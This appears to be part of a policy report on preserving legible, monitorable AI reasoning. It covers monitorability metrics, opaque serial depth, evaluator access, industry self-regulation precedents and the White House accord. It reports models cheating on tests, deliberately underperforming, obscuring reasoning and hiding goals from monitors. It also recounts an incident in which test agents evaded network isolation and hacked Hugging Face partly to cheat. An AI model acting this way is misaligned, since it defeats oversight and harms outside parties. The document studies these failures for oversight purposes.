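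They want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning, along with details of the model's design that the outsiders can validate, to check that the text exists and matters. The most obvious bad result is that the text disappears. But access to the text isn't enough, because a developer could hand over every word from a looped model that does most of its computation between the words.

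Readability is easier to score. A language model calibrated against human raters grades the reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and a falling average suggests that the reasoning is drifting away from ordinary language. But the average can hide unreadable reasoning. If nine chains of thought in ten score 4 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 3.6, even if the unreadable tenth comes from the longest and riskiest tasks. Davies and Bearman therefore want results for each type of task. A company could also keep the score high by training its model to produce reasoning that looks nice but is less informative.

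Whether readable text reflects the real computation is the hardest thing to measure, because it can fail to do so in several ways:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. Testers slip a hint into the question and see whether the reasoning admits to using it.
- The model may benefit from the extra computing it does while writing, although the words reveal little about that computing. Testers change or remove part of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the words matter.
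- The exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Testers paraphrase the reasoning, and a drop in performance is a warning sign.

Davies and Bearman want all of these tests run before and after the later stages of training, because each test can miss what the others find. If a company reported only the hint test, its model could score well by admitting to using hints in quizzes but still leave out important considerations in real work.

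OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that complete faithfulness, as researchers call this property, is too strict a standard and may be impossible to measure. A model doing long multiplication might not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows arithmetic can still follow the working. The researchers care only about whether a monitor can predict what the model does. That is sensible for the kinds of misbehaviour a developer has thought to test, but faithfulness tests are still useful as a rough check on other kinds.

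The measure for detection is the share of harmful actions that get past the monitoring system in standard scenarios. A developer could improve its result by testing a stronger monitor than the one it normally runs, so Davies and Bearman ask it to report any important differences between the two. They leave out whether the monitor covers all the work it should. This is a large omission because OpenAI's monitor wasn't running during the Hugging Face incident, so a perfect detection score would have made no difference.

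The last measure, uplift, is how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. A small uplift can mean that the reasoning has become useless, or that monitors have become better at judging actions, which would be good news. A steady uplift can also mislead. Suppose a monitor catches 30% of bad behaviour from actions alone and 80% with the reasoning. If those figures fall to 20% and 70% a year later, the uplift is still 50 points, but the monitor with the reasoning now misses 30% of bad behaviour instead of 20%. Developers should therefore publish both detection rates as well as the difference.

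### How OpenAI compares monitors

Guan and colleagues built a suite of tests in which the same monitor sees only a model's chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. In tests of OpenAI's models, the monitor did much better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions and final answer alone, and best with everything. The result for actions and final answer alone is a rough guide to how much oversight would remain if a developer lost legible reasoning entirely.

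To score the monitor, the researchers have to know what the model did. They can give the model an impossible programming task. If its code passes the tests anyway, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find signs of cheating. For some mathematics and physics problems, experts listed every route to the solution they could think of. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly took one of those routes, so the monitor has to find that route in the reasoning.

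Hints are trickier, because a model that picks the hinted answer might have picked it anyway. Suppose a model chooses answer D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. The true share could be higher, and nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. The researchers therefore give a monitor a full score for catching the hint's influence if it flags at least 71% of these D answers.

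The basic score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag, with variations for the hints and the solution routes. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and 10% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Simple accuracy would be a poor substitute because if a model misbehaves once in 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

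Guan and colleagues also tried the suite on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. When they rewarded one model for being generally hard to read, its score fell sharply. When they penalised another for mentioning three topics, its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, perhaps because those topics rarely came up in training. A developer that ran only a few of the evaluations could easily have missed that decline.

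The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between views because all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret reasoning from other OpenAI models more easily.

An apparent decline in monitorability can also be a false alarm. During one OpenAI training run, the monitorability score seemed to drop on a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped deliberately underperforming, so they had been grading the monitor on ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the model is really reacting to the test, and the rest to score the monitor. If competitors had treated that drop as a broken promise, they would have punished OpenAI for a statistical error.

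In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the test data and the scoring code, but held back evaluations that use private or restricted data. It also promised to publish results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability "remains an important layer" in its safety strategy, a condition that OpenAI itself judges.

### What the leading developers disclose

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They rated all three the same, with full disclosure on uplift and partial disclosure on everything else. "Partial" typically meant a company covered only one method or kind of task, put the results in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

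Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item, though that reason holds only if partial reports count. The only item all three developers disclose fully is uplift, which Davies and Bearman rated 2 out of 5 for how well an outsider could verify it, the lowest rating among the items they chose.

The audit measured openness, so a company could get full marks even if the results it disclosed were terrible. It relied on public documents, which mostly describe the developers' own private tests, and it covered only three companies. The scores used to choose the five measures also depended partly on judgement. One author assigned them and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers.

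Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe specific tests, so that developers could use the best methods available and would find it harder to train for the test. But the companies define legibility and faithfulness differently, and their results are hard to compare. A common set of tests, with some questions kept secret, would probably be worth the extra risk that developers game it.

### Measuring the design before training

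Those tests have to be run on a model, but *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the model's design. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through something people can read. Calculations done in parallel don't add to it, because it counts only steps that can build on one another.

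A small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output shows how to count steps. Multiplications that happen at the same time count together as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals.

| Part of the network | What it does | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiplies, then applies a simple function | 2 |
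| Second layer | Multiplies, adds four numbers, applies the function | 4 |
| Output | Multiplies, adds four numbers | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

If the network writes a readable word after each pass and starts the next pass from that word, its opaque depth stays at 9 however long it runs. If it instead feeds its internal numbers back in for ten passes without writing anything, the depth is 90.

Real models are much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of the company's Gemma 3 models they studied and 11,662 for the largest. Calculating these limits by hand can take hours. The researchers also released a program that takes seconds, although its limits are about 28% higher.

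The result depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from Redwood Research, suggests a rule that a checker can apply before training begins. Written reasoning counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code, and the developer does not then add outputs that lack such meaning or turn the words into a code for another kind of data.

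By this rule, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Reasoning without text multiplies a model's depth by the number of unwritten steps, so models that do this could soon far exceed that figure. Looping raises the depth only if it makes the whole computation longer.

A low figure doesn't guarantee legible reasoning. Ordinary training doesn't change the depth, so a developer could grade a model's reasoning in training until it was useless to a checker, or let it drift into a private vocabulary, and still report the same number. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a Google model that produces many words in parallel and revises them over several passes. It found that the model kept most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warned that different training could make the internal workings of future models much harder to understand.

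A high depth figure can also be misleading. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, to a flaw in their definition, because that depth comes from long chains of very small calculations. Depth works best as an early warning that a design needs closer testing.

Redwood Research wants companies to report the depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Companies could report depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, which would reveal little about the design. An outside evaluator could confirm the figure by interviewing staff, without seeing the design, as long as employees had a way to tell the evaluator if the company was lying.

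That would be more useful than the statements companies make now. OpenAI's Pachocki has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Interviews would also have limits, since an honest engineer may understand only part of a model.

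### What an outsider can detect

Some breaches leave traces in the finished model, but others are visible only in a company's records.

| What a developer might do | Would tests of the finished model show it? | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Let reasoning drift from ordinary language | Yes | Raw reasoning |
| Build a model that can do more without writing | Mostly | Permission to test it with written reasoning turned off |
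| Switch to a looped or latent design | Only indirectly | Design details or a confirmed depth |
| Grade the chain of thought in training | Not reliably | Reward code, training records and interviews |
| Leave internal work unmonitored | No | Records of internal use |
| Use a less legible model internally | No | Access to internal models |

Grading the chain of thought is the most troublesome of these. Davies and Bearman call grading pressure the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning, but give it 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, for outside verification. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers reasoning that the company exposed to this pressure. A company could probably have kept such a problem quiet.

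A checker could test how faithful the model's reasoning is before and after the later stages of training, without the developer having to reveal its methods. If the reasoning becomes much less faithful, something in that training probably caused it. But the comparison can't show whether the developer broke a rule against grading the reasoning or damaged it by accident.

Even a clean result can be hard to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access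 to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

### How much access evaluators have had

METR has had more of this access than most. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be trusted. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, says that METR's published report left out details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, but that this didn't affect the report's conclusions.

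Later that year, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and internal documents, and let it interview key employees. METR also asked how much training pressure might have affected the chain of thought. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but objected that a model might be able to hide a bad goal without writing anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

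For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw chain of thought from OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its text. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

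Anthropic has since agreed to wider access for a single investigation. After Claude models mistakenly gained internet access during security tests, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from before and after the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

Government evaluators can lose access too. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including versions it hadn't made public. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a year later the company declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute could still test the model afterward, but too late to get problems fixed before launch.

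### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Rivals can train their own models on raw reasoning, cheaply copying abilities that were expensive to develop. The reasoning may also contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. Designs are even more sensitive, because a competitor may need only the main idea to copy one. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share design information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks.

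These arguments are strong against publishing everything online, but weaker against showing it to a few evaluators under strict rules. A rival would probably need many chains of thought to copy a model, while an evaluator can learn a lot from a controlled sample. The evaluator can study the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, and a depth figure can replace some of the design details. Some risk of a leak remains, and it grows with every person who sees the material.

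Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the evaluator's work. In the Opus 4 review, Anthropic marked each cut in its public report, and METR, which had seen both versions, confirmed that the cuts were small and reasonable. METR still couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, so readers had to trust METR's account of them.

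## See whether the companies share a reputation

AI developers would have more reason to let checkers in, and to press each other to do the same, if they thought one company's failure would hurt them all. Companies in other industries have learned this from accidents they didn't cause. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco complained that his company had been "doing fine until Exxon spilled all that oil".

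Companies share a reputation when outsiders can't tell them apart, so one company's failure harms them all. Barnett and King describe several cases in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. When one drug company recalled a product, shares in a group of 50 competitors fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Governments also sometimes hold a whole industry responsible. American officials couldn't work out which chemical companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged every chemical producer a fee towards the clean-up.

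### Help a careless rival, or stand apart from it

Suppose a careless company has a one-in-ten chance of a serious accident each year, and that the public would also blame a careful competitor, costing it $500 million. The carelessness then costs the competitor an average of $50 million a year. The competitor could justify spending up to that much a year to make the careless company safe, perhaps by lending it engineers or helping to pay for inspections.

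The careful company could also spend $10 million on proving that it is different. If the proof halves the damage, it saves $25 million a year, but the careful company then has half as much reason to care about the other's safety. If the proof is so convincing that customers would switch to the careful company after an accident, that company might profit from the accident. Companies therefore have the most reason to police each other when none of them can easily separate its reputation from the group's.

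### The nuclear industry's institute

American nuclear operators were in that position after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electric utilities' shares fell across the industry. Later that year the utilities that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants and spread good practice. Its founding chairman explained that an event at any American plant would affect all of them: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

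The institute's teams included experienced staff from other utilities, who knew what a well-run control room looked like. They watched people work and reported what they saw to the utility's chief executive. The institute also rated each plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Rees describes private annual meetings where the institute's president showed the chief executives how every plant had done. Members of Responsible Care faced peer pressure too, but they had graded themselves, whereas a nuclear executive's peers knew that a bad rating had come from inspectors.

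The ratings also mattered to the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The utilities owned the insurer jointly, so an accident at one could cost them all money. To be insured, at least one utility, Philadelphia Electric, had to have the institute send the insurer every evaluation of its reactors. An insurer with those reports could charge a badly run plant more or refuse to cover it. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could order a reactor to shut down.

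### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested all of this. The institute's president, Zack Pate, later wrote a history of the case for the company's board, and Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the regulator (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse and that managers were unwilling to confront people about poor work. They told the chief executive. A year later they returned earlier than usual and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to raise another problem in private. That month, managers at the regulator, the NRC, also named Peach Bottom as one of six plants that needed more inspection.

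The institute's inspectors saw some improvement in October 1986 and raised the rating to 4. Five months later, on 24 March 1987, the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, it ordered the plant to shut down its one running reactor. Supervisors had known about the sleeping, according to testimony from the NRC (1988). In interviews for the company's own investigation, people also described video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

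The institute hadn't discovered this. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators to the regulator after complaining to the company's managers without result.

Pate thought the fault lay at head office and the company was scapegoating the operators. When Philadelphia Electric refused to show the institute its interviews, he insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company gave in. In January 1988 he told the board that its reorganisation wouldn't work because it left the same managers in charge. He also asked the company to send his letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin said in his covering note that management accepted full responsibility and had already hired 29 people from outside. Austin and the chief executive left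 the company in 1988.

The institute deserves credit for identifying the management problem more than two years before the shutdown and for refusing to let the company play it down. But two years of private warnings didn't make the company fix it, and the institute couldn't close the plant. It isn't clear whether operators were already sleeping on duty when the inspectors raised the rating.

Pate had much more influence once the regulator had shut the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the company's executives in September 1987 and told them the plant wouldn't restart soon. When the NRC reviewed the company's recovery plan, it considered the institute's concerns along with its own. The company could no longer ignore Pate without risking more months of lost production.

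### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors became more reliable. Industry figures show that a typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and about once a year by the early 1990s. These automatic shutdowns protect the reactor, but frequent ones are a sign of faulty equipment or operator mistakes.

Over the same period, the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, utilities installed better instruments and bought training simulators, and operators gained experience. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every American utility with a reactor belonged to the institute, so there was no similar group of outsiders. The institute probably helped, since its inspectors found real faults and told people who could correct them, but nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused.

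### What Responsible Care did for the industry's name

The chemical industry offers better evidence on shared reputation itself. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they compared the share price five days after an accident with the price predicted from the wider market's movements.

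Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, close to what the company that had the accident typically lost over the whole period. After 1989, the loss to other companies was negligible.

Investors reacted differently to members' accidents after the programme began. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than one at a non-member. Afterwards, it hurt them about 0.3 points less. Members of the programme were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members were.

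Barnett and King think information explains the change. Members gave thousands of plant tours and spent millions on advertising, and the association helped them respond quickly when something went wrong. But the researchers didn't measure how much any company communicated, so their explanation is an informed guess. They did check whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster explained little. New government data on plants' emissions may also have reassured investors, although that should have helped after accidents at non-members too.

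If outsiders gained as much as members, it is odd that anyone paid to belong. Lenox's 2006 paper, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, examined this using ten years of data on chemical companies. The evidence was consistent with companies joining to keep alive a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than to get a benefit reserved for members. If so, they were like the dye works owner who fits a filter because the scheme might collapse without her.

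These results are troubling because there is also evidence that Responsible Care did little or nothing to reduce pollution. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without improving an important part of its conduct. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective" but worries that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

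A more charitable explanation is that the programme may have reduced the accidents that investors in this study were reacting to. That would have given them some reason to stop treating each accident as a warning about the whole industry, though better public relations may still explain much of the change.

Companies that share a reputation can protect it by behaving better or by persuading people to worry less, and persuasion is often cheaper. An AI developer could reassure the public by publishing a few readable extracts of a model's reasoning while the rest became harder to follow. Someone judging the promise would need to look at tests of how well the reasoning can be monitored, because the public could be reassured even if the reasoning were no longer legible.

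### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

AI developers had an accident of their own in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using fewer safeguards than in its products. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. They got around both restrictions and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, largely to try to cheat on the test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

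When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

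Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he also called for "radical transparency", as ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Nobody can repeat Barnett and King's test to find out whether the attack hurt OpenAI's competitors, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. AI shares fell in mid-September, but by then the companies' leaders had called for slower development, which would threaten profits whatever the public thought of the attack.

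There is better evidence that the attack changed opinion about AI as a whole. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin lists the attack first among three causes of a shift in public opinion, ahead of people's misuse of AI and a gradual build-up of warnings. If he is right, people who read about OpenAI's failure became more worried about every company's models.

Writing about the attack, OpenAI also said the risks "extend beyond OpenAI" and need the whole industry's attention. This is probably true, since other developers' models will soon have similar abilities, but it is also convenient for the company at fault. After Bhopal, Union Carbide's chairman likewise said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue."

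### What the other developers did

The industry's first public responses differed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists four statements from the week after OpenAI's admission. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive argued that freely available models help defenders, and got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to back a letter supporting them. On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing. On 28 July Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that giving everyone powerful AI would guard against a few companies controlling it. Each proposal suited the business of the person making it, though they may all have been sincere.

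In the fourth statement, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki.

Support was uneven, according to figures quoted by Zvi (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By the evening of 28 July, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Employees of Elon Musk's xAI were notably absent. If the attack had frightened all the companies equally, their employees would probably have signed at more similar rates, although organisers may have recruited harder at Anthropic.

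OpenAI itself changed the most. It paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing.

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the warning sign in late May, which may be the most useful lesson for other developers. Philadelphia Electric had also tried to limit what outsiders saw, but Pate could invoke the industry's own safety institute, and a regulator was deciding when the plant could reopen.

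### Nine hours in September

The companies' public positions moved much closer together on Saturday 12 September. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. At ten that morning, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace the improvement of their models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction at seven in the evening.

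The four companies had a common reason to agree. An election was 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to be seen doing something about AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. A ban would have applied to all four, no matter whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

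David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, was more skeptical. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. His dare is a reasonable test, because a company can agree with an essay without changing what it does.

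Some of what followed did require the companies to give something up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day would be much harder to mislead than visitors who come when invited. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

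The limits on speed were much less definite. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on them with help from governments, and Martin doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI wants to slow down alone. The September statements show that the companies' leaders saw a shared threat, but they are weaker evidence that the companies will police each other, because any leader who had stayed silent that Saturday would have looked reckless by comparison.

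### Why AI developers are not nuclear operators

An American utility in the 1980s usually had a monopoly in its own area. When Peach Bottom shut down, customers couldn't move to a better-run utility in another state, so other utilities gained little from the shutdown and could help without losing much. AI developers, by contrast, sell similar services to the same customers, who can often switch within days. They also guard their methods closely, and a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI the way nuclear staff inspected each other's plants would learn valuable secrets. AI inspectors will therefore probably have to come from outside the industry.

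An AI developer can also gain by appearing safer than its competitors. This could encourage developers to keep reasoning legible if customers could tell which ones did. But it also gives a developer less reason to help its competitors become safer.

Investors seem to distinguish between chemical companies when they have the information to do so. *Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization* proposes that after an accident with a particular chemical, investors lower their valuations of other companies according to how much of that chemical they use. If people reacted to AI in the same way, an accident with a looped model would do the most damage to other developers of looped models. Developers that had kept written reasoning would suffer less, provided outsiders knew which companies used which design. Publishing each model's opaque serial depth would help outsiders tell the designs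 apart.

Developers abroad are a harder problem. Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar moment in September. An accident with a Chinese model could bring new restrictions on American companies, even though they would have had no way to inspect the developer beforehand. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

The nuclear industry eventually dealt with a version of this problem. After Chernobyl in 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War formed a world association to review each other's plants. Soviet and American plants, however, were not competing for the same customers.

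## See what governments will do if the promise fails

Philadelphia Electric received private warnings for two years but replaced its managers only after a federal regulator shut its plant. A government can also change companies' behavior before it acts. A company that expects a law may try to make it unnecessary, and economists have worked out how far the company will go to do so.

### Just enough to avoid a fight

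Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). It starts from the fact that getting a law passed takes ordinary people a lot of effort and money, because they have to learn about the problem, organise, and out-lobby companies that know more and have more money. They will do this only if they expect the law's benefits to them to outweigh that effort and money.

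A company can improve voluntarily before the government passes a law. Each improvement leaves less for a law to add, until passing one is no longer worth the effort. A company that understands this will improve only up to that point.

Suppose a town lies downstream of a factory and could win a law that would remove 60% of the factory's pollution. Each percentage point removed is worth $10,000 a year to the town and costs the factory $8,000. Winning and defending the law would cost the townspeople the equivalent of $200,000 a year. If the factory does nothing, the law is worth $600,000 a year to them and they will fight for it. If the factory voluntarily removes 40%, the law would add only 20 points, worth $200,000, and they have no reason to fight for it. The factory therefore stops at 40%. It pays $320,000 a year instead of $480,000, and it saves whatever it would have spent on lobbying.

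The cost of campaigning determines how much the factory cleans up. If a campaign cost $500,000, the factory could stop at 10%. If it cost $50,000, the factory would have to go to 55%. So the theory predicts that companies will clean up more where people are better organised.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on toxic releases in US states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily people could organise. Where membership was higher, and the threat of regulation therefore greater, companies cut their releases more. This fits the theory, but there are other possible explanations. States with more conservationists may also have stricter inspectors, or managers who care more about the environment. Local groups can also embarrass a company in the newspapers without getting a law passed, so some of the pressure may have come from bad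 publicity rather than the threat of legislation.

### A bargain, or a weaker rule?

In this example, the town ends up with $400,000 either way. Under the law it would gain $600,000 but spend $200,000, while under the voluntary arrangement it gains $400,000 and spends nothing. The voluntary arrangement also leaves the factory better off, and nobody pays for lobbyists. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation of this kind leaves everyone at least as well off as a political fight would have.

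The river still gets a third less clean-up than the law would have required (40 points instead of 60). Whether that is a good bargain depends on two assumptions in the example. The first is that the people who would campaign are the same people the pollution harms. If half the harm falls on a village downstream that has no vote in the matter, the factory can ignore that half. The second is that passing a law always takes an expensive fight. If legislators were about to act anyway, the voluntary offer gives the public 20 points less clean-up without sparing it a fight.

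If the factory later slips back to 30%, the law becomes worth $300,000 again and the town should restart its campaign, but it can do that only if somebody notices the slip. A company whose failures are hard to see can promise 40%, wait for the campaign to end, and then deliver 20%.

All three problems are worse for legible reasoning than for rivers. Unreadable reasoning may harm people who have no dealings with the developer, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Outsiders can't see most of the ways a developer might break its promise. Very few voters know what a chain of thought is, so a campaign to keep chains of thought readable would be expensive even if the public were alarmed about AI in general. If the theory is right, developers under pressure will probably offer things the public already understands, such as auditors and board committees, and say little about how their models reason.

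### Surveillance and threats

Short and Toffel, who also studied the factory audits, asked when companies keep a promise to police themselves. Their paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), uses a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduced or waived penalties for facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations. That gave every facility a reason to say it was policing itself, even if it had no intention of doing so.

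Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two results look contradictory, since an inspector is a kind of threat. Short and Toffel explain the difference by motive. A manager who already wants to obey the law finds it easier to get money and attention for compliance if inspectors visit often, and resents complying less if they visit her rivals too. A manager who signs up because the agency has threatened her company mostly wants the threat to go away, and signing achieves that. Another explanation is that threats bring in companies that would never have volunteered and would have done badly anyway. The study can't fully separate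 these explanations, but both are reasons to trust a promise less if the company made it under threat of a penalty.

They conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. That is a problem for AI, where there is little ordinary enforcement.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. No Chinese developer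 signed either.

The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. Each company should:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
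- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all of this.

None of the four commitments, as quoted there, mentions a model's reasoning. The first comes closest, because reading the chain of thought is one way to monitor a model's alignment, but a company could also meet it by watching only what its models do. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer adopted latent reasoning and replaced its chain-of-thought monitor with a weaker one that watches actions, an auditor could truthfully report that the weaker monitor was working as intended.

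Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

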